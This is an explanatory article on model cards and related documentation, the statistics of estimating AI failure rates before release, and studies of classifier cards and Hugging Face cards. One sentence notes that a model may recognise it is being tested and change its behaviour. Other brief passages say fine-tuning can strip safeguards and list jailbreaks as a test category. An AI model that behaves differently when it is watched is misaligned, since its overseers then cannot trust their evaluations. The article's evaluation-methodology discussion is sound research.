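# Model cards for foundation models, and whether they can support quantitative evaluation before deployment

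## What model cards are, and what it takes to evaluate a model with numbers

A model card is a document in which the makers of an AI model state what the model is for, how they tested it and where it fails. Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto proposed the format in 2018, when a typical model did one job, such as deciding whether a person in a photograph was smiling. Developers have since written model cards for models that write software, answer medical questions and hold conversations. It is much less clear what a page of test results can tell readers about how these models fail in actual use.

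Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) coined the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. It refers to any model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks, either by training it further on examples of the new task (fine-tuning) or by writing instructions for it (a prompt). They chose "foundation" because such a model is unfinished and serves as a common base on which other people build products. One of their examples, OpenAI's GPT-3, could perform a task described in the prompt, although nobody had specifically trained it to do this or expected that it could. Some developers let anyone download a model's trained parameters and run the model on their own machines, which makes it an open-weight model. Others offer access only through their own services.

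### The card and its relatives

The original proposal was modest in size. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, asked developers to release one or two pages with each model. They presented the paper at a conference in January 2019, which is why people usually date the template to that year. It has nine sections:

- Model details: who built the model and when, its version, type and licence, and where to send questions.
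- Intended use: the uses and users that the developer had in mind, and uses that fall outside them.
- Factors: the groups of people, instruments (cameras, for instance) and environments across which performance may vary.
- Metrics: the performance measures, the reasons for choosing them, and the method for estimating uncertainty.
- Evaluation data: the test datasets, why the developer picked them, and any preprocessing.
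- Training data: the same for the data the model learned from, or at least some basic distributions where the data are proprietary.
- Quantitative analyses: results for each factor and for combinations of factors, such as older men, with confidence intervals where possible.
- Ethical considerations: sensitive data, possible harms and who would bear them, and what the developer did to reduce them.
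- Caveats and recommendations: anything left over, such as groups missing from the test data.

Mitchell and colleagues intended the two-page card for seven kinds of reader: machine learning practitioners, developers of other models, software developers who build on the model's output, policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt the model, knowledgeable individuals who want to customise it, and people affected by its decisions, who might use the card to seek a remedy. They filled in the template for two classifiers, the smile detector and a scorer of toxic comments. They called the card "one transparency tool among many", acknowledging that its accuracy depends on its writer's honesty, and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise the format tightly enough to prevent misleading results.

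The model card was a companion to the datasheet, a slightly older proposal for documenting data. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) took the idea for *Datasheets for Datasets* from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. A datasheet has questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. It covers what goes into a model, while a model card covers how the trained model performs. Gebru and colleagues add that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

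A system card covers the model along with its interface, the tools it can call, the filters around it and the monitoring behind it. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat, compares a model to an engine, which needs the rest of the car to be useful. The paper credits Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk arises in the system as a whole. In practice, the name doesn't reliably indicate what a document contains. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards that report safety tests of their leading models, while Google favours the term "model card" and Microsoft uses "Transparency Notes". Meta has a library of 22 system cards, most of which explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank posts.

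All of these let the developer decide what to include. To address this, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) proposed another document in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, a periodic report on 100 indicators that the developer does not choose.

### Measuring a failure rate before release

A model card can contain many numbers without showing how often the model will fail. To learn this from testing before release, a developer needs a definition of failure, a sample of situations, a grader, a measured failure rate, and a rule for what to do about the result.

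Suppose a developer worries that a new assistant invents references. The developer could define a failure as any response that cites a nonexistent publication. It samples 1,000 typical user requests, runs the model on each, and has a grader (a person or another model) check the citations. Twenty responses fail, so the misbehaviour rate, the share of responses that fail, is 2%. The decision rule, written down before anyone saw the results, might be to hold the release unless the developer is reasonably confident that the true rate is below 3%.

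Which of two models looks safer can depend on how failure is defined. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports failure rates under narrower and broader definitions, based on 9,000 responses per model to the same 90 prompts. The open-weight model GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1% of responses, while Gemma, also open-weight, almost never did. But Gemma failed to refuse in 14.1% of responses, substantially more often than GPT-OSS.

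Then there is the matter of how far to trust the 2%, since another draw of 1,000 requests would have produced a slightly different count. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard treatment: regard the test items as a random draw from a much larger population of possible items, and work out how much the result would vary from one draw to the next. For a rate p measured on n independent items, the size of that variation is the standard error:

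√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.02 and n = 1,000, this comes to 0.0044, or 0.44 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates compatible with the measurement, extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured rate, here from about 1.1% to 2.9%. The release narrowly passes. If the developer had stopped at 500 requests and found ten failures, the measured rate would still be 2%, but the interval would run from 0.8% to 3.2% and the release would not pass under the same rule.

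The formula assumes that test items are independent, but they often come in related groups. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule), has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misreads one passage is likely to get several questions wrong together. When Miller accounted for this grouping in real results from Anthropic's models, the standard error was three times as large as the simple formula gives. Repeated sampling raises the same problem, because 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts are not 100,000 independent trials.

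Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), are much too narrow on benchmarks of fewer than a few hundred items. The extreme case is a test with no failures. With p = 0, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even after only ten trials.

There is a better calculation when no trials fail. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is known as the rule of three, and it means that n trials without a failure bound the rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The bound is about 1% for 300 trials and 0.003%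 for 100,000.

Many safety tests are nearer the small end of that range. AdvBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a run with no failures puts an upper bound of about 0.6% on the failure rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how little this helps a developer who wants to know whether a change has halved a failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05%. A model at the higher rate would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time, and a model at the lower rate 77% of the time, so a run with no failures hardly distinguishes them. The same benchmark is adequate at a failure rate of 1%, and Kaur objects to critics who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether.

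Whether a bound on the failure rate is low enough depends on traffic, because the expected number of failures is the rate multiplied by the number of responses. If a service gives ten million responses a day, a true failure rate just under 0.003% would still produce nearly 300 failures daily.

### Five questions

The same five questions apply to every card, test and law in the sections that follow.

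1. Which uses do the test items represent?
2. What did the testers measure, and with what uncertainty?
3. Could someone else repeat it?
4. What result would have stopped the release?
5. Did anyone later compare the number with real use?

The 2019 template partly covers the first three. It has sections for intended use and test data. Mitchell and colleagues also asked for confidence intervals, and they wanted the test datasets to be public so that third parties could use them.

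Repeating a test on a foundation model, though, requires both the dataset and details of the elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and settings that testers used to draw out what the model can do. In their 2024 proposal, Bommasani and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Google compared its Gemini model's score directly with GPT-4's, although Gemini's prompts called for step-by-step reasoning and GPT-4's did not. Different software implementations of MMLU can also change scores enough to reorder the models. In early 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from the US standards institute NIST, still described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". An outsider who wants to check a developer's own (first-party) result with an independent (third-party) test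 therefore needs details that a two-page card has little room for.

The template has no section for stating what result would stop a release. Its "decision thresholds" are the scores above which a classifier answers yes. Mitchell and colleagues meant the card to accompany a model after a review had found that the foreseeable benefits outweigh the foreseeable risks, so the decision to release has already been made by the time anyone reads the card. The template also has no section for checking the numbers against later use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI include such a check in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They fix their graders before release, record a predicted rate for each kind of misbehaviour, and run the same graders on real traffic afterwards. They write that the estimates can inform the decision to release, but they name no rate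 that would block it.

### Why the first question is hard for a foundation model

The standard error and the rule of three both apply to the population of situations the test items come from. The developer of a single-purpose classifier can say roughly what that population is. Mitchell and colleagues imagine a model for use in one workplace and suggest two test sets, one that matches the people who work there and one with children, the elderly and others from outside.

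Nobody can write down the equivalent for a foundation model. In their 2021 report, Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that writing documentation requires a clear idea of the decisions it will inform, but people can adapt a foundation model for countless applications. Test designers also have to know in advance what to test for, and people discover some abilities only when they start using the model, as happened with GPT-3's ability to learn from prompts.

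An overall failure rate is the average of the failure rates for each kind of use, weighted by that use's share of the total. For example, a hypothetical model might fail on 0.1% of programming requests and 2% of medical questions. If 5% of its traffic is medical and the rest is programming, its overall failure rate is about 0.2%. For a customer whose traffic is 30% medical, the same model's overall rate is 0.67%. Both figures are correct, and a larger test set would only estimate one of them more precisely. A benchmark also has weights, set by how many questions of each kind its authors happened to collect.

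Better statistics help with part of this. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, offers a formal framework for interpreting benchmark results. According to the trade site Executive Gov, the framework separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across a broader population of similar questions. Accuracy across the broader population is closer to what a buyer wants to know, but those questions may still be very different from the requests that a hospital or a software team will send.

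The other approach takes the weights from real use. Williams and colleagues take the openings of real conversations with an earlier model and have the new model write the next response. This also makes it harder for the model to recognise that it is being tested, which could change how it behaves. The sample represents only the traffic it came from. For their main forecasts, that was ChatGPT conversations without file attachments, from people who let OpenAI use their data. It excluded business accounts and traffic through the programming interface, which other companies use to build the model into their own products.

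## Cards for single-purpose classifiers, 2019 and 2026

A classifier sorts each input into one of a few fixed categories, so it can fail in only a few ways. A smile detector can miss a smile or report one that isn't there, and anyone with labelled photographs can count both mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues demonstrated their template with two cards, both for classifiers. In November 2026 OpenAI published a card for a classifier that finds images of child sexual abuse, and Mitchell co-wrote an assessment of it.

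### The smile detector

The smile detector's developers fine-tuned a face-recognition network to label faces as smiling or not. They intended it for light uses, mainly for younger audiences: drawing cartoon smiles on photographs, finding the smiling pictures in a collection, and describing images to blind people. They ruled out using it to judge emotions because annotators had labelled the photographs based only on physical appearance.

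Both the training and the test photographs came from CelebA, a public dataset of celebrity faces, so the card's numbers measure the detector's performance on other pictures of celebrities. A blind person's phone snapshots may be quite different. Mitchell and colleagues list camera, lens, lighting and humidity as things that could affect the results, but they could not test any of these because CelebA has no labels for them. They also could not test race or skin type, although Joy Buolamwini and others had already shown that commercial face-analysis systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

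The card gives four error rates:

- False positive rate: of the faces that are not smiling, the share that the model labels as smiling.
- False negative rate: of the smiling faces, the share that it labels as not smiling.
- False discovery rate: of the faces that it labels as smiling, the share that are not.
- False omission rate: of the faces that it labels as not smiling, the share that are.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that the operator of a surveillance system wants few misses, while the people under surveillance want few false alarms. They recommend publishing all four rates and explaining which ones the developer gave priority. The rates also depend on the threshold score above which the classifier calls a face smiling. Raising the threshold reduces false positives and increases false negatives. The card uses a threshold of 0.5, at which all four rates fall between 4% and 14%.

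Mitchell and colleagues then broke the rates down by age, gender and the two combined, which is called disaggregated evaluation. The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for the other groups, meaning that a much larger share of the older men labelled as smiling were not smiling. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, so the model missed more of their smiles.

An overall score can hide a higher error rate in a small group because that group barely affects the total. If 5% of the photographs show older men, and a model gets 14% of those wrong and 5% of the others, its overall error rate is 5.45%.

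The case for looking at combinations of groups comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. She wrote about Emma DeGraffenreid, who took part in a failed 1976 lawsuit accusing General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired plenty of women and plenty of Black people. But the women were white secretaries and the Black employees were men in the factories. Like the company's hiring totals, a model's error rates can look acceptable for each sex and each race separately even if they are high for Black women.

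The result for older men needs careful reading because a false discovery rate depends on what share of the group is smiling. Suppose a model misses 10% of smiles and wrongly reports a smile on 10% of other faces, regardless of the group. In a group of 100 people of whom 50 are smiling, it labels 45 smiles correctly and adds 5 false ones, a false discovery rate of 10%. If only 20 of the 100 are smiling, it labels 18 correctly and adds 8 false ones, and the rate rises to 31%. Older male celebrities may have smiled in fewer of their photographs. Comparing false positive rates as well would help show whether this explains the result, which is a good reason to publish all four error rates.

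Error rates are also less certain for small groups, so the card includes 95% confidence intervals, which Mitchell and colleagues calculated by bootstrap resampling. In this method, testers draw photographs at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until they have a new set of the same size, and then recompute the error rate. They repeat this many times to see how much the error rate varies.

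Based on this evidence, Mitchell and colleagues suggested that the detector might not suit a diverse audience. They thought it was most useful for tasks where detecting smiles matters more than detecting their absence, such as an app that collects "fun moments" from a photo library. Even then, many of the photos it selected of older men would show them not smiling.

### The toxic-comment detector

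The other example card covers TOXICITY, which Jigsaw, a unit of Google, developed in 2017 and offers to websites through its Perspective API. It estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that they would probably leave the discussion. Jigsaw trained it on comments from sites such as Wikipedia and the New York Times, labelled by crowd workers. The card's recommended uses are helping human moderators and giving feedback to people writing comments, and it lists fully automated moderation as a use to avoid.

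To test whether the model treats groups equally, Mitchell and colleagues used an artificial test set, made by swapping different identity terms into the same template sentences. Every group therefore appears in both toxic and harmless sentences. Real comments would have made a poor test because online abuse falls disproportionately on some groups, so a model could learn to associate a group's name with toxicity and still do well on such data.

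Their measure was pinned AUC. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Pinned AUC calculates this for comments that mention one identity term, mixed with comments about other groups. If the model scores harmless sentences containing "gay" above toxic sentences about other people, the pinned AUC for "gay" drops.

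The card compares two versions of the model. Version 1 did badly on several terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", which matched what some users had already noticed. Version 5 performed more evenly after Jigsaw worked on the problem. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a card at launch might have exposed the bias sooner, and that every new version needs a new card. Anything a customer builds on the scores also needs rechecking with each new version. OpenAI warns in the developer guide to its general moderation model that it plans to keep upgrading the model, and that policies based on the model's scores may need recalibration.

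Pinned AUC works well for comparing groups or versions, but it's not much help in planning because it has no threshold. A website can't use it to work out how many harmless comments the filter would flag. According to the card, the template sentences are also a small set of very specific comments. To get an error rate, the website would have to pick a threshold and count mistakes on its own comments.

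### OpenAI's classifier for abuse images

Online platforms find known images of child sexual abuse by hash matching, which compares each upload with digital fingerprints of verified images. A new image has no fingerprint on file, so platforms also use classifiers that estimate whether an image shows abuse. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* said fewer than five such classifiers were on the market. It argued that their makers have little incentive to publish rigorous tests, because they have few competitors and the test material is illegal to possess.

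OpenAI (2026) released its CSAM (child sexual abuse material) Image Classifier and the tool's model card on 16 November. The card was the first for any classifier of this kind, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST makes free safety software, including Coop, a review tool through which approved organisations can use the classifier.

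The card covers an offline evaluation on a fixed set of labelled images and an online evaluation on images that users had uploaded. OpenAI depended on the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children for the labelled images. The Center is an American non-profit that receives reports of such material and keeps data from past cases under access controls.

The most striking offline result is a difference by race. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier's main signal caught 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups on the card. At these rates, the classifier would miss 387 of every 1,000 abuse images tagged Black and 97 to 155 of every 1,000 in the other groups, so it misses the Black-tagged images two and a half to four times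 as often.

Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of this size unless the group was tiny. If the test set had only 100 abuse images tagged Black, the usual confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 52% to 71%, still well short of 84.5%. The gap might be different on a real platform. Rodriguez and colleagues warn of unequal protection only if the test set is true to life, and they point out that American racial categories do not measure anything biological.

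According to ROOST, the card also shows weaker results for images of the youngest children and states that OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video.

For the online evaluation, OpenAI compared the new classifier with the tool it already used. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives the main estimates: the new classifier would catch about as many abusive images with 48% fewer flags, and a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse. The second estimate follows from the first, because the same number of correct flags among 52% as many flags makes each flag 1.9 times as likely to be right. OpenAI's reviewers would therefore check about half as many images for about the same result. The estimates are less informative for another company, since the share of flags that were correct could have doubled from 2% to 4% or from 40%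 to 80%. The comparison also doesn't show how many abusive images both tools missed.

Three companies tried the classifier before launch, and each reported a different kind of figure. At fal, which hosts image-generating models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. Invideo AI, a video-making service, said that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, which sells moderation software, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. These figures should not be compared or averaged, because fal's is the share of flags that were right, SafetyKit's is the share of abusive items that the classifier caught, and invideo AI's depends on the company's own rules as well as on the classifier.

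Rodriguez and colleagues think the card gives organisations what they need to set thresholds and decide when a person should look at an image. It also shows developers and funders where to direct their efforts. They want OpenAI to investigate the racial gap and demonstrate improvement. They can't tell whether OpenAI's classifier is better or worse than others, since no other developer has published a card. They also say that the field lacks common standards and that developers depend on sensitive datasets that other organisations hold. They expect classifiers trained on other collections, such as the UK's Child Abuse Image Database, to perform differently.

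Two of the authors have a stake in the subject. Mitchell was the lead author of the original template, and Camille François works with ROOST, which distributes the classifier. Still, the number the authors emphasise most is the least favourable to OpenAI.

These tests are much harder to repeat than those in the 2019 examples. Anyone can obtain CelebA or the template sentences, but possessing the images in OpenAI's test set is a crime in most countries. The card calls for shared, independent benchmarks, and ROOST has begun a research project, led by Rebecca Portnoff, on the accuracy of these tools.

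### A deployer's calculation

ROOST also mentions, and the card explains, that precision, the share of flags that are right, can be very different on a held-out test set and on live traffic. For example, suppose a comment filter finds 90% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. On a test set in which half the comments are toxic, 99.9% of its flags are right.

Now put it on a forum where 1 comment in 10,000 is toxic. Ten million comments include 1,000 toxic ones, of which the filter finds 900. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,000, which is about 10,000 harmless comments. Only about 8% of the flags are right, though the filter is exactly as good as it was before. In general, if the filter finds a share r of toxic comments, wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, and a share t of all comments is toxic, then

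precision = rt / (rt + f(1 − t))

When t is very small, even a tiny f produces more false flags than there are toxic comments to find.

The forum's owner can use this to choose a threshold. The table adds a stricter threshold, at which the filter finds 70% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 0.01% of the rest. It also adds a more hostile forum, where 1 comment in 100 is toxic.

| Per 10 million comments | Toxic comments found | Toxic comments missed | False flags | Flags that are right |
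|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold, 1 in 10,000 toxic | 900 | 100 | about 10,000 | 8% |
| Stricter threshold, 1 in 10,000 toxic | 700 | 300 | about 1,000 | 41% |
| Original threshold, 1 in 100 toxic | 90,000 | 10,000 | 9,900 | 90% |

Automatically deleting flagged comments on the calmer forum would remove about eleven harmless comments for every toxic one, so the owner will want people to check them first. If the forum receives ten million comments a day and each check takes 30 seconds, the original threshold requires about 91 hours of checking a day, or twelve moderators working eight-hour shifts. The stricter threshold requires about 14 hours, or two moderators, but lets through another 200 toxic comments a day. The owner can decide whether catching those 200 comments is worth paying ten more moderators.

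A breakdown by group is useful for the same kind of calculation. OpenAI's figure is 61.3% for images tagged Black, and the figure for all others is roughly 87%. A platform could therefore expect the classifier to catch about 84% of abuse images if a tenth of them show Black children, and about 74% if half do.

The forum's owner can measure precision by having moderators check 500 flags in a trial run, which would give the 8% to within about 2.4 percentage points. Missed comments are harder to count, because on the calmer forum there are only 100 of them among the nearly ten million comments the filter passed. For that figure the owner has to rely on a labelled test set, which means relying on the developer's card. Few organisations can legally collect abuse images, so a deployer has hardly any other way to learn how many of them a classifier misses.

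The owner can turn two error rates into a staffing decision because the filter has only one task and every error is a wrong label that a moderator can recognise and count. The owner also knows that the filter will process comments on this forum, and can measure what share of them are toxic.

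## Cards for open-weight models on Hugging Face

An open-weight language model has no fixed task, unlike a comment filter. People train it further and build it into products that its developer may never hear about, so they depend heavily on the documentation the developer wrote beforehand.

Many model cards are on Hugging Face, a company that hosts more than two million models for anyone to download. Each model's page displays the developer's README file under the label "Model card". Hugging Face adopted the format after Mitchell moved there from Google, and it offers developers an optional template.

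### The 500 most popular models

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had a card, 425 (85%) had a licence and 376 (75.2%) had safety-specific fields. Only 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy, which lists the uses that the developer prohibits.

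The last figure depends on whether one counts Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen, a family of models that makes up 19.2% of the sample. Neither the cards nor the licences mention the policy, so Chae and colleagues left it out. Counting it would have raised the share to about 40%. Leaving it out seems right for a study of documentation, since someone who reads only the card would not learn that the policy exists.

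Even a policy that appears in the card may be hard to enforce. About 61% of the models have permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which let anyone use the model for any purpose. Chae and colleagues argue that a separate list of prohibited uses conflicts with such a licence. Developers of open-weight models also have few ways to find out how people use them.

To see which risks the cards discuss, Chae and colleagues searched them for keywords in twelve categories from a NIST guide to the risks of generative AI. The most common categories were information security (288 models); chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers (256); and harmful bias (183).

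Probably fewer than half of these cards discuss weapons of mass destruction, because the keyword list also matches unrelated text. The list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers includes every word that starts with "capabilit", so a card that advertises a model's coding capabilities counts. "Capabilities" is also on the information security list, along with "availability". "Environment" counts towards environmental impact even when the card is explaining how to set up the software.

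Even in the right context, a keyword shows only that the developer mentioned a subject. A card that warns of possible "harmful content" and a card that reports 30 harmful answers to 1,000 test prompts would both count as mentions. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often rely on such general warnings, without explaining how the model was tested or what went wrong.

The quality of a model card is harder to measure than its length. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, first tried to rate how clearly and accurately developers had described their models, but their raters disagreed too much, so they instead used 22 yes-or-no questions about whether a document covers a topic. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, graded the coverage of each topic in 100 Hugging Face cards as detailed, mentioned only or absent.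 Most cards described the model's architecture in detail. About 65% had something on safety evaluation, but much of it was superficial.

Bhat and colleagues give a good example of useful detail from Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, a single-purpose model that finds people, bags and faces in images. The card lists conditions in which the model may fail: objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, objects more than 20% hidden, and dark lighting. A shop could check whether its own cameras produce images with any of these problems.

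### Popularity and depth

Chae and colleagues also found no relationship between a model's popularity and the thoroughness of its card. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of safety keywords. The developer's identity was a much better predictor. Cards from Meta and Google tended to use many of the keywords, while Qwen's used few.

All 500 models are very popular, however, so this result doesn't rule out a difference between popular and obscure models. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, by Bajcsy and Keyrouz of NIST (2026), covered models with a wider range of popularity. It compared each model's downloads with the number of words its card shared with a draft documentation standard. The correlation was weak (0.31 and 0.33) in two samples that included little-used models, and effectively zero (−0.04) among the most popular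 models.

The top 500 models are unusual. In December 2025 Hugging Face hosted 2,305,649 models, and 753,881 of them, about a third, had no card. In the remaining cards, the two most common words, excluding words like "the", were "information" and "needed". Hugging Face's template contains the placeholder "More information needed", so many developers probably uploaded the template without filling it in.

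### A proposed safety card

Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card for open-weight models. Its most original part is a record of the other models that influenced the one being released. Developers often train a model on text generated by another model, or use another model to grade its answers, and the new model may pick up the older one's behavior, including what it refuses to do. On the proposed card, developers would list these models, what each contributed and, if known, what share of the training data came from them.

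The form also has fields for how the model responded to five kinds of misuse: direct harmful requests, reworded requests, role-play, gradual escalation over several turns, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards). The developer enters the size of the test set and whether people or another model graded the answers. The sample entry reads "Refuses 95% of direct requests". If the test had 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 91% to 99%, and with 1,000 prompts, from 93.6% to 96.4%. A reader can calculate the interval from the form, but the form has no space for the interval itself, for a result that would have stopped the release, or for a later comparison with real use.

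Benchmark results are optional. Chae and colleagues consider them less important than information about a model's origins, because they think nobody can fully understand a model's safety without knowing which systems shaped it. The results may also be optional because they apply only to the exact version the developer tested, as the form's notice to people who modify the model suggests. Further training can weaken or remove a model's safeguards, so a hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own records has to test it again, whatever the original card reported.

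A list of influences can't replace quantitative results. A buyer who learns that one model imitates another still doesn't know how often either fails, so they have no basis for choosing between two candidates before spending money on fine-tuning.

Some legal scholars argue that mandatory disclosures such as privacy notices rarely inform anyone. Chae and colleagues reply that people who build on models are more technically capable than ordinary consumers. They accept that developers may disclose selectively and suggest outside audits and checks by the hosting platform. Most of this is voluntary for now because the main disclosure laws focus on models trained with far more computing power.

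### Earlier counts

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found in *What's documented in AI?* that 32,111 of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face (43%) had a card in October 2022, and that these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Of the cards, 74.3% had a section on training, 17.4% on limitations and 15.4% on evaluation. Among cards for the 100 most-downloaded models, 39% had a section on limitations and 47% on evaluation. The share of cards with each of these two sections was falling over time.

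Liang and colleagues analyzed the cards' evaluation sections with software that groups sentences by topic. They found results in 27% of the sections and a description of the test data in 38%. The first figure is probably too low, because they removed tables from the cards before the analysis, and many developers put their scores in tables. The results they found were mostly overall scores without a breakdown by group.

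In a later study of many more models, *Responsible AI in the OSS* (open-source software), Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues collected data on 456,545 usable models in June 2024. They found that 15.9% had evaluation documentation and 2.2% had documentation of risks or limitations.

The drop in risk documentation from 17.4% in 2022 to 2.2% is smaller than it looks, because the 2022 figures are shares of cards and the later ones are shares of all usable models, with or without a card. As shares of all models, the 2022 figures become 6.6% for evaluation and 7.5% for limitations. Part of the remaining drop comes from stricter counting, since Chakraborti and colleagues removed placeholder text, which some training software inserts automatically. On these numbers, evaluation became more common while risk documentation probably did not.

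Among 7,092 models with public training data and a known size, the odds that developers had documented risks were 2.5 times as high if they had reported an evaluation.

Models with higher benchmark scores were less likely to have risk documentation. Chakraborti and colleagues looked at 789 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face ranked language models by their average score on six benchmarks. Overall, 8.7% of these models had risk documentation, and an increase of one standard deviation in the average score was associated with 53.4% lower odds of having it. For a model with an 8.7% chance of having risk documentation, that would lower the chance to about 4.3%.

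Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that competing for rank distracts developers from documenting risks. The evidence for this is thin, because 8.7% of 789 models is only about 69, and the analysis adjusts for more than twenty other characteristics, such as the size of the model and the team. They also recorded only whether risk documentation was present, not whether it was adequate.

### Does adding a card change anything?

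Liang and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether a better card affects how much people use a model. They started with the 5,000 most-downloaded models and kept those from 2021 or 2022 that had no card or a card of at most 100 words. From these they sampled 42 models to receive new cards. A co-author, a Hugging Face employee with a background in AI research, spent about 40 minutes writing each card, and the cards averaged 597 words. The team uploaded 26 of them in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later.

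Downloads could have risen or fallen in those weeks for reasons unrelated to the cards. Liang and colleagues therefore randomly chose 92 control models that met the same conditions, and left their cards alone. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after each upload, and divided each model's figures by its own earlier average so that the most popular models would not dominate. Their method, difference-in-differences, fits this equation:

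Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂P + β₃TP

Y is a model's adjusted weekly downloads. T is 1 for models that received a card and 0 for controls, and P is 1 after the upload and 0 before it. β₁ is the difference between the groups before the upload, and β₂ is the change among the controls. The change among models with new cards is β₂ + β₃, so β₃ is the effect of the card. If downloads had risen by 5% for the controls and by 15% for the models with new cards, β₃ would be 10 percentage points.

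In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards and by 2.4% for models without them. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% for models with new cards (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the controls showed no clear change.

Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, because fewer people were choosing models. But Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, so it doesn't explain why only the second batch showed an increase. The second batch had 16 models, so a few that happened to become popular could account for much of the rise. Liang and colleagues call for larger randomised studies.

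A clear rise in downloads would still not show that cards help people choose well. A card that accurately reports a high failure rate should put some people off, which would have counted as a bad result in this experiment. Downloads might rise because more people found a suitable model, or because a well-written card persuaded them to try an unsuitable one. A direct test would give people a task, several models with different failure rates on that task, and either good or poor cards, then count how many people pick the right model.

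### Attempts to get better cards

Documents labeled "model card" do not necessarily cover more than other documentation. Bhat and colleagues applied their 22 questions to 132 documents: 50 popular Hugging Face cards, 24 GitHub cards, 28 company cards, and 30 GitHub documents that never mention model cards. On average, the Hugging Face cards covered about as much as the 30 unlabeled GitHub documents. Across all 132, only 32% listed uses to avoid and 35% discussed ethics or bias, while fewer than 10% gave any measurements to support that discussion.

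They concluded that developers need help while building a model, and wrote a tool called DocML. It works inside JupyterLab, a program where data scientists write and run code. DocML displays the sections of a model card beside the code, explains what belongs in each, and warns the user about empty sections before exporting the card. It also links sections to the relevant code, so that a user who changes the code can find the text to update.

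Bhat and colleagues tested the DocML tool in a study of 16 people, half of whom worked without it. Each person received a poor model card and the code behind it, and spent about 40 minutes choosing a model, changing it and improving the card. Three of the eight DocML users added something about ethics, and nobody in the other group did. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if the tool had no effect, all three would be in the DocML group by chance one time in ten.

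The tool did not make the cards more accurate. Bhat and colleagues planted three contradictions between the card and the code, and most people in both groups fixed only one. The researchers also note that a laboratory is a poor place to study reminders, because they had just told every participant about model cards.

Even complete cards are hard to compare if every developer organises them differently. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names across the 100 Hugging Face cards and documents for five leading models. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52 and licences under 8. The researchers propose a core of 20 to 30 fields that developers would also publish in a machine-readable format.

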